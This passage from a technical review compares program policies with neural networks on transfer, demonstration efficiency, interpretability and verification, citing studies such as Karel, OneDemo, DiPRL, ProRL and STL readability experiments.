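The new comparison is also uneven. Rajabpour and colleagues tried 216 combinations of settings for their network, with three runs of each, and then trained the best one 30 times. For LEAPS, they reused published results from five runs. *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* (Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis, 2024) compared LEAPS's learned space with a search over the programs themselves. In a thesis on the same work, Carvalho (2024) reports that plain hill-climbing, which makes small changes to a program and keeps the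 improvements, significantly outperformed LEAPS. So the network beat the programs LEAPS found on two tasks, but the same language may contain better programs.

### Parking and a sparse maze

Inala and colleagues reported that their state machines transferred to tighter parking spaces than those in training and that neural networks did not. Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines and 15 neural networks, and tested each on 100 starting positions with spaces of the sizes used in training and 100 with tighter spaces.

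| Measure | State machines | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average success, training gaps | 26% | 86% |
| Average success, tighter gaps | 16% | 18% |
| Solved all 100 positions, training gaps | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 |
| Solved all 100 positions, tighter gaps | 2 of 30 | 0 of 15 |

Rajabpour and colleagues see a slight advantage for the state machines because two of them solved everything, but this is weak evidence. If policy type made no difference and two of the 45 policies succeeded, both would be state machines 44% of the time. The networks' success fell far more when the gaps shrank, mainly because it had been much higher to begin with. Neither method produced a reliable driver.

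Rajabpour and colleagues still expected programs to outperform neural networks on some problems, and they designed a maze to show it. Karel's usual mazes have narrow corridors, so a robot can escape by following the wall on its right. The new maze has corridors two cells wide, which makes wall-following unreliable, so the robot needs some record of where it has been.

FunSearch, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score well, produced breadth-first search after 21 rounds. This textbook algorithm explores outwards from the start, keeping the cells still to be explored in a queue, until it reaches the goal. The program solved every test maze, both at the training size of 20 × 20 and at 100 × 100. A recurrent network averaged 0.09 on the small mazes and 0.11 on the large ones, so it had not learned the task even at the training size.

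The program had more information than the network. It reads the complete map of walls and the position of the goal, then returns a whole route before the robot moves, while the network sees only the cells next to the robot and the robot's last action. This difference strongly favours the program, and Rajabpour and colleagues had just shown in Karel how much a difference in inputs can distort a comparison. They also ran FunSearch only once, with a language model that had very likely seen breadth-first search many times in its training data.

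Giving a network the whole map might not be enough either. In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied language models that solve shortest-path problems directly, without writing a program. The models did well on maps they had never seen but consistently failed when the routes were longer than in training. Letting them compute for longer improved their results but did not remove the problem. So a language model may be able to write a search program that works at any distance, yet be unable to carry out a long search itself.

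In 2026, Rajabpour and colleagues published a later version of the study under a new title, *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* ("OOD" means out of distribution, or unlike the training data). In the first title, they had said that common benchmarks undervalue programs. In the new abstract, they put more weight on the networks and say that, after a few changes, the networks can match or exceed the programs' transfer on all three older benchmarks. The maze still appears on their project page.

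The later version also proposes two conditions for transfer. The set of possible policies must contain one that transfers, and the learning method must be able to find it. Inala and colleagues made much the same distinction in 2020 when they argued that their state machines were both "realizable" and "identifiable".

In the grid games, the 3 × 3 filter fails the first condition because no choice of weights lets it respond to a distant object. The network trained on 10,000 detectors fails the second because training doesn't find the right weights, even though they exist.

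### What carries over to a few demonstrations

The programs in these studies were all learned from a neural teacher, a reward or a simulator, rather than from a handful of human demonstrations. The retrained networks also had plenty of experience. Each Karel network was trained for two million steps, and for three of the five tasks the training included every possible placement of robot and goal. By comparison, five demonstrations of a grid game contain at most 300 expert actions.

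The results therefore don't overturn the finding that program policies need far less data in Nim and Checkmate Tactic. Narrower inputs could help a network in those games, but Silver and colleagues had already tried two networks that score each cell from its surroundings. The network with a small window couldn't represent most of the tactics, and the one with a large window needed at least 100 demonstrations.

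A network's failure in one set-up is weak evidence about networks in general. The standard convolutional network lost partly because it had a separate output for every cell, which none of the programs had to cope with. The same caution applies to PLUNDER's driving tasks, where networks trained by behaviour cloning also did poorly.

The Karel results also suggest an experiment that requires no reward. A researcher could train each learner on grid games up to 20 cells wide, with as many demonstrations as it needs, and test it on boards 100 cells wide. A policy built on scans should be unaffected by the larger boards. An eight-layer network might still work in Nim, where three nearby cells determine the right click, but it should fail wherever the right click depends on something distant.

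### Neural learners that start from one demonstration

Silver and colleagues tested networks that started with random weights and learned only from the demonstrations. Many current neural systems for robots also train in a simulator, use pretrained models, or build in assumptions about how motions relate to objects. Some need just one demonstration.

In *OneDemo*, Qian, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a system that edits a recorded movement to suit a new scene. A language model first divides the demonstration into stages and names the object that matters in each, such as a mug while the robot reaches for it and a shelf while the robot puts the mug down. If the mug is 10 cm further left than in the recording, the system shifts the reaching stage 10 cm left. A neural network then decides how long each stage should last and what further shift or rotation to apply. It learns by trial and error,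 and its only feedback is whether the whole task succeeded.

On 15 simulated robot-arm tasks, OneDemo's best version within 200,000 practice interactions succeeded 92.7% of the time. OneDemo reached that version after about 53,700 interactions on average.

Qian and colleagues also measured what each part contributed. With the automatic shifts but no learned timing or corrections, the average success rate was 67.3%. Learning the timing raised it to 89.7%, and learning the corrections added the last three points. About two thirds of the attempts succeeded because of the designers' built-in assumption that a movement still works if it is shifted along with its object. This assumption plays a similar role to `shifted` in the grid games.

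The assumption also limits what OneDemo can do. The objects may move, but their shapes and the task stay the same. Within a stage, the robot carries out the edited movement without reacting to what happens. OneDemo's success rate was 75.2% in a football task that requires constant adjustment and 56.8% in a task that involved pulling with a stick.

OneDemo can also produce training data. For nine two-handed tasks, Qian and colleagues used it to turn one demonstration into 1,000 successful ones per task, then trained a recurrent network on them by ordinary behaviour cloning from images. The network succeeded 99.6% of the time, compared with 76.3% for the same type of network trained on an existing set of 1,000 generated demonstrations. Both figures are somewhat optimistic because each is the best of several evaluations during training.

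Behaviour cloning can therefore work from one original recording if another system generates more demonstrations from it. But that system needs a simulator that reports success. With such a simulator, a Nim learner could play thousands of practice games against the perfect opponent and might not need expert demonstrations.

The number of demonstrations is no longer enough to compare such systems, as this summary of what each one received shows.

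| Learner | Expert demonstrations | Practice | Main help from designers or pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical program policy | 1 to 11 | None | Five-method language, named cell values |
| Fully convolutional network | 100 to 500 for perfect play in two games | None | The same weights at every cell |
| Karel network with last action | None | 2 million steps | Narrow view, last action |
| FunSearch maze program | None | 21 rounds of rewriting and testing | Pretrained language model, full map |
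| OneDemo | 1 | About 53,700 interactions | Stages and objects from a language model, object positions |

By this accounting, OneDemo solves a problem with far more feedback, so it doesn't refute the case for program policies. But it does show that networks don't always need thousands of demonstrations. If a robot has a good simulator, practising in it may take less work than designing a language. The results on the grid games are still the more relevant evidence for tasks with a few recordings and no way to practise.

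### A checklist for a fair test

A new comparison between programs and networks would be much more informative if it met five conditions.

- Give both learners the same observations. If the program can read the whole map, the network should receive it too, and if the network sees only nearby cells, so should the program. Memory counts as well, including a record of the last action.
- Give both the same prior knowledge, or measure what the difference is worth. A program that knows about relative positions should face a network that shares its weights across the board. If a pretrained language model writes the program, the comparison should include a pretrained model that acts directly. Practice and rewards should be available to both learners or to neither.
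- Spend the same effort on tuning. Trying 216 settings for one method and copying published scores for the other can create a winner. Researchers should choose all the settings without looking at the test instances.
- Vary the instances, in training and in testing. The training set should rule out shortcuts, such as a Nim tactic that only works when the left column is taller. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, found that a handful of examples without shortcuts taught pretrained language models to combine program steps, while ten times as many examples with shortcuts did nothing. The test set should include boards well beyond the training sizes, and many more than nine of them.
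- Repeat the training with several random seeds and several sets of demonstrations, and report every run. The share of runs that learn the training task should appear next to the share of those that transfer, because a method that transfers perfectly but learns one time in fifteen is a poor choice for anyone who can only train it once.

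## Checking whether people can read the program

A designer might choose a program over an equally good neural network because people can read it. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, observed that researchers commonly support the claim that programs are readable by presenting a few and calling them interpretable. A better test is to give the program to somebody else and see what they can do with it. The result will depend partly on the program's length.

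### The size of the learned policies

The table describes the highest-scoring policy that Silver and colleagues learned for each game from all 11 demonstrations. A method call is one use of any of the language's five methods, so `at_action_cell(cell_is_value(stick))` counts as one detector and two method calls.

| Game | Detectors | Method calls | Calls per detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence In | 9 | 40 | 4.4 |
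| Nim | 11 | 32 | 2.9 |
| Stop the Fall | 17 | 50 | 2.9 |
| Checkmate Tactic | 23 | 60 | 2.6 |
| Reach for the Star | 34 | 151 | 4.4 |
| Chase | 97 | 244 | 2.5 |

Fence In has the fewest detectors, but they are long, so its policy has more method calls than Nim's. The handwritten Nim tactic has 6 detectors and 16 method calls, about half as many as the learned policy, which plays no better. With one detector per line, the Chase policy would fill about two printed pages.

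The driving and robot-arm programs that PLUNDER learned from unlabelled recordings have a similar spread in size, from 22 to 196 nodes. A node is one element of the program, such as an operator or a number.

### One clause in English

Silver and colleagues print one clause of the policy for Stop the Fall, the game where a parachutist has to land clear of fire. The clause selects the opening click. With names in place of the original icons, it reads:

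```
at_action_cell(scanning(up, cell_is_value(parachutist), cell_is_value(drawn_block)))
and at_action_cell(scanning(up, cell_is_value(parachutist), cell_is_value(fixed_block)))
and at_action_cell(cell_is_value(empty))
and not at_action_cell(shifted(up, cell_is_value(drawn_block)))
and not at_action_cell(cell_is_value(green_button))
and at_action_cell(shifted(down, cell_is_value(fixed_block)))
```

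The two scans up from the clicked cell must reach the parachutist before any block. The clicked cell must be empty and must not be the green button. It must have a fixed block directly below it and no drawn block above it.

The check for a green button is unnecessary, and so is the test for a drawn block just above the click, which the scan for drawn blocks already covers in its first step. Without these two tests, the clause fits in one sentence: click the empty cell that rests on a fixed block and has no blocks between it and the parachutist. With one parachutist, at most one cell fits this description, because any other cell in the column either has no fixed block beneath it or has one between it and the parachutist.

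The shorter version also makes it easier to notice that the clause never mentions fire. On a board without fire, the parachutist could land safely on the ground, but the clause would still make the policy place a block first. The extra block does no harm. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that this could add an unnecessary click, but they saw none when they examined how their policies behaved.

They call the clause "a positive testament to the interpretability and intuitiveness of the learned policies". But they designed the games, the language and the experts, so they knew which tactic to look for. They did not run a user study, and the clause contains only 6 of the policy's 17 detectors.

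### The policy that runs is a vote

A person reads the MAP policy, but the weighted vote of up to 25 policies chooses each click. The vote performs slightly better than the MAP policy, so the two must sometimes choose different clicks.

How far they can disagree depends on the weights. Suppose the MAP policy has a share q of the total weight and allows m clicks on the current board. Each of those clicks gets at least q/m. Any other click can get at most 1 − q, even if all the other policies agree on it. The vote is therefore certain to choose a click that the MAP policy allows if

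q/m > 1 − q, or equivalently q > m/(m + 1).

A share above one half is enough if the MAP policy allows only one click, but the share has to exceed 80% if the policy allows four. A designer can avoid the problem by running the MAP policy alone and accepting slightly worse play.

In other systems, the gap between the mixture and the single program can be much larger. *DiPRL* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) studies policies made only of if-else statements and learned from rewards. An earlier method, π-PRL, trains a weighted mixture of many such programs, then extracts the most probable one and trains it further. DiPRL adds a penalty for spreading the weight across programs, so nearly all of it ends up on one program during training. The table gives average rewards over three runs.

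| Task | π-PRL mixture | Program extracted from it | After further training | DiPRL program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, a grid world with a locked door | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| HalfCheetah Hurdle, a simulated running robot | 250 | −849 | −444 | 724 |
| Ant CrossMaze, a simulated four-legged robot | 363 | −506 | −224 | 220 |

Anyone who reads the extracted program to understand the mixture is reading a far worse policy. DiPRL's single program does better than the extracted one on all three tasks, but the mixture still has the highest average in Ant CrossMaze. Using a single readable program may therefore reduce performance somewhat there, though the scores varied widely between runs.

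DiPRL penalizes the entropy H of the weights, a measure of how spread out they are. The largest weight is at least e^(−H), so at an entropy of 0.1, extracting the top program discards less than 10% of the weight. The same bound applies to the vote in the grid games, where the MAP policy has more than half of the total weight if the entropy of the 25 weights is below ln 2, or about 0.69.

### Tests that a reader can fail

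Hu and colleagues say that someone still has to verify whether DiPRL's programs really are easier to interpret, and they leave studies with people for future work. They also warn that users may trust a policy too much because its syntax is readable. A good test would have right and wrong answers, as these tasks do:

- **Predict the next action.** The reader gets the program and a board and says what the policy will do. On a Nim board six cells high, a random guess is right one time in twelve.
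- **Find a planted fault.** In the Nim program, a researcher could replace "the diagonal cell is not empty" with "the diagonal cell is a stick". A reader who checks only positions with two columns left will miss the fault.
- **Make a correct edit.** The reader gets a Nim program that works only when the left column is taller and has to add the missing case. The researcher then plays the edited program on new boards.

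Someone who can trace a single click through the program may still miss a fault, because finding it means thinking of a board they haven't been shown. The experiment also needs a control group that watches recorded games without seeing the code, because people can learn a lot by watching, as they did when predicting scripted agents in the study by Jha and colleagues.

### People checking formal rules

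In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested 62 people on formal specifications, which are logical rules that a robot's plans must obey. The rules used signal temporal logic, which adds time to logical formulas. For example, G[0,20](x < 5) means that x stays below 5 from time 0 to time 20.

Participants saw starting positions in a grid version of capture the flag, each with a rule for the blue team. They had to say whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win, whether some could lose, or whether no plan could obey it. After instructions and practice questions with feedback, each person judged 30 cases drawn at random from 60 and earned 67 cents for every correct answer.

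The average score was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the rules were valid, meaning that every plan that obeyed them would win, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants did lean towards that answer, and were usually right about valid rules and wrong about rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it. Stopping there is dangerous in a safety check, because the purpose is to find losing plans.

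Scores rose only modestly with familiarity with formal methods (a correlation of 0.28). The 13 people who rated themselves most familiar were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Presenting the rules as English text or decision trees made no detectable difference compared with raw formulas, although participants preferred the text. Length had no clear effect either, but the rules were all fairly short, with 17 to 49 symbols.

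Predicting a policy's next click should be easier, since it involves one board instead of every possible plan. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a multi-year study of how people misunderstand a related logic, included a task closer to prediction, in which people decided whether a given sequence of events satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that these participants, who all had some training, were right more often than the participants in Siu's own experiment. They had the most trouble with sequences that did not satisfy the formula. But checking whether a policy wins from every starting position is harder than predicting one click, because the reader again has to consider many possibilities.

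Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described formal specifications as interpretable. None had tested this claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

### Correcting a program without seeing the code

Kim, He and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations*, studied correction. They recruited 20 competitive football players with no programming background. Each player wore a mixed-reality headset and taught one of three tactics, such as luring a defender away from a teammate, by acting it out twice while explaining it aloud. A vision-language model turned the recordings into a program.

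The players first inspected a diagram of the program's decisions, then watched simulated plays with a spoken reason for each step. They never saw the code. At each stage they could give one round of corrections by speaking and by marking the diagram or the field. The model then rewrote the program. The players scored the program with a rubric before and after their corrections. Kim and colleagues report that the corrections significantly improved how well the programs matched what the players intended, and that players found the system easy to use.

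This is encouraging evidence that people can repair a policy with explicit conditions and branches. The study didn't directly test whether they can read a printed program, since players saw a diagram and replays instead of the code. The players also already knew the tactic because they had just taught it, whereas someone inspecting an unfamiliar policy has to work out the tactic first. The study compared each program only with its own earlier version, so we can't tell whether the players could have corrected a neural policy equally well after watching it play.

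### Replacing the reader with a score

User studies are expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper measures. Bashir and colleagues had one copy of GPT-4 explain a program in plain language and another copy rebuild the program from the explanation alone. A third copy rejected explanations that used programming jargon. The score is how similarly the best of five rebuilt programs behaves to the original.

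They tried this on policies for MicroRTS, a real-time strategy game. They made less readable versions by adding lines of code that didn't change the policy's behaviour. The table shows how often the rebuilt program chose the same action as the original.

| Version | 20 computer-written policies | 10 human-written policies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94% | 98% |
| Some useless lines (10 or 38) | 87% | 92% |
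| More useless lines (23 or 71) | 73% | 85% |

A different program picked at random from the same set also matched 73% of the computer-written policies' actions. By this measure, an explanation of the most cluttered version was no more useful than guessing at random which program it described.

The redundant tests in the Stop the Fall clause are clutter of the same kind, so removing them might help readers more than the small reduction in length suggests. However, the experiment shows only that clutter confuses GPT-4, which may know the game better or worse than a human reader does. An incomplete explanation can also score highly. In one example, the rebuilt program had lost a nested loop that gave priority to training workers, but it behaved the same as the original because the player lacked the resources for anything else early in the game. Bashir and colleagues say that user studies should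 remain the gold standard.

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* uses two simpler measures, the time a computer takes to choose an action and the size of the policy in bytes. The time stands in for a person's effort to work out one action, and the size for the effort to read the whole policy. To make the comparison fair, the researchers first rewrote every policy as plain Python that performs one operation at a time. They compared about 40,000 policies, which included linear formulas, two kinds of decision tree and small neural networks.

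The two measures, running time and size, often disagree. A decision tree is quick to run because each decision follows a single path, but a network with a similar number of parameters can take up less space. User studies of other kinds of model have generally found decision trees easier to understand than equations. This matches the timing results but not always the size results.

Neither measure suits a program with loops. A scan along a chess diagonal might check 2 cells on a 3 × 3 board and 29 on a 30 × 30 board. The check on the larger board would be far longer if written out one operation at a time, but a person looks along the diagonal in both cases. The researchers acknowledge that loops would need more work because the size of the written-out policy changes with the state.

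### Does a smaller program play worse?

Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, present ProRL, which writes short programs for factory scheduling. A factory has to decide which job each machine should do next, and the aim is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. The program doesn't pick a job directly. It chooses among five familiar rules of thumb, as in this example:

```
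if 1.00 + 0.79*LD - 0.84*AM + 1.20*AO - 0.84*JD - 1.84*ST > 0:
    choose the job with the most work remaining
else if -1.11 - 0.24*LD + 1.66*AM + 1.35*AO - 1.98*JD + 1.46*ST > 0:
    choose the job with the fewest operations remaining
else:
    choose the job with the shortest next operation
```

AM is the share of machines that are free, and AO is the share of operations that are ready to start. LD measures how uneven the machine loads are, JD does the same for the jobs' remaining times, and ST for the individual operation times. If all five are 0.5, the first sum is 0.235, so the program chooses the job with the most work remaining. If ST rises to 0.8, the first sum falls to −0.317 and the second is 0.453, so the program chooses the job with the fewest operations remaining.

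A reader can calculate which choice the program will make, but explaining that choice is harder. Hu and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4.1 to interpret this program. Its summary was that the program puts jobs with the most remaining work first when many operations are available and "resources are balanced". If "resources" means machines, this is backwards. LD is zero when the loads are equal and rises as they become uneven, and its weight is positive, so uneven loads favour that rule. The likely cause of the error is the name "machine load balance", which suggests the opposite of what the feature measures. Hu and colleagues propose checking such explanations against the signs of the weights, which requires a program whose weights people can read.

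They limited ProRL's programs to a depth of 4, meaning at most four conditions on the way to any choice, because large programs are hard to understand. They argue that deeper programs perform better, but they base this on a theorem, not on experiments with different depths. Under the theorem's assumptions, the best program of depth d falls short of the best possible policy by at most

(L_V + L_Q) / (1 − γ) × cᵈ.

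Here L_V and L_Q limit how quickly the value of a state or an action can change between similar states, and γ is the weight on future rewards. Each condition divides a region of states in two, and c, which is below 1, describes how much the regions shrink at each level. The program makes one choice per region, so its mistakes get smaller as the regions shrink.

The guarantee improves slowly with depth. Suppose there are five features, each ranging from 0 to 1, and each level halves the range of a different one. After four levels, the longest distance across a region has fallen by only 37%, from √5 to √2. A full program, however, grows from 15 conditions at depth 4 to 31 at depth 5, with six numbers in each condition. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the loss, so a deeper program may be no better in practice.

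Results from the 40,000 distilled policies suggest that the trade-off depends on the task. In a simulated lunar landing, policies could be simplified up to a point without losing reward, and a small neural network offered the best compromise. In Pong, a decision tree offered the best compromise, and the more complex policies failed to solve the game. In Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 input features, none of the policies reached the target score. The number of input features best predicted how readable a good policy could be, at least by the two computer measures.

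On all 16 sets of problems in the main comparison, ProRL's short programs produced schedules closer to the best known ones than a neural network that chose among the same five rules. For 100 jobs on 20 machines, the programs' schedules took 1.02% longer than the best known schedules, compared with 7.06% for the network's. Stronger neural methods that build or improve whole schedules beat ProRL on most of the smaller problems. ProRL also trained separately on each problem, so a factory manager might have a new program to read for each one. Hu and colleagues leave studies with human readers to future work here too.

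### Verification, pruning and repair

Verma and colleagues (2018) preferred programs because people can interpret them more easily and software can verify them. Verification doesn't require a human to read the program. The designer states a property, and a solver either proves that it holds in every allowed state or returns a state where it fails.

DiPRL learned a program for cart-pole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, that is short enough to verify by hand. It achieves the maximum score with one condition:

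push left if −0.16 − 0.31x − 2.1v − 6.6θ − 2.3ω > 0; otherwise push right.

The cart's position and velocity are x and v, and the pole's angle and angular velocity are θ and ω, with positive numbers to the right. Suppose the designer wants to know whether the program can push left while the pole is leaning right by at least 0.1 radians. Assume the cart is within 0.5 of the centre and both velocities are between −0.1 and 0.1. The sum is largest when every variable takes its lowest allowed value, which gives

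−0.16 + 0.155 + 0.21 − 0.66 + 0.23 = −0.225.

This maximum is below zero, so the program never pushes left in any of these infinitely many states. If the cart can be anywhere from −2.4 to 2.4, the maximum rises to 0.364, and the program does push left near the left end. A person has to decide whether that is a fault, and it may not be, because tipping the pole further to the right lets the cart follow it back towards the centre.

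In 2018, Bastani and colleagues applied the same idea on a larger scale to decision trees that their method, VIPER, trained to imitate neural networks. They proved that one tree could never lose a simplified version of Pong and that another kept the cart-pole stable. Their 769-node tree for Atari Pong has 385 endpoints, each covering one region of states, which is few enough for a computer to check every one.

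A proof about the tree doesn't apply to the network it copies, and the tree may play worse. When Hu and colleagues ran VIPER as a comparison for DiPRL, its trees averaged 164 on a lunar landing task where the network scored 283. The proof also covers only the property that the designer thought to state. The "policy verification" in the ProRL paper is a plot of 20,000 sampled decisions, which can reveal a fault but, unlike a proof, can't rule one out.

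Solvers can also verify neural networks, but the computation needed grows quickly with network size. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* reports that verification times for small networks fell exponentially as the networks became simpler. The study doesn't compare these times with those for trees, because trees and networks need different verification software.

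The same kind of software can safely prune a policy. It can search for a board on which deleting a test would change the clause's answer, and if no such board can exist, it can delete the test. In the Stop the Fall clause, this would remove both redundant tests and cut the number of method calls from 18 to 13.

Repairs are easier to control in a logical program policy than in a network, where changing one weight can affect the score of every action. Adding an "and" clause to the policy can only allow more clicks, and adding a test to an existing clause can only allow fewer. To prevent the extra block in Stop the Fall, for example, a designer could add a test for fire anywhere on the board, so that the clause allows no clicks when there is none. But if no other clause allowed the green button in that state, the policy would click at random, so the designer would also have to extend the clause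 for the button. The designer would also have to run the repaired program alone, because in a vote the other 24 policies would still have the fault.
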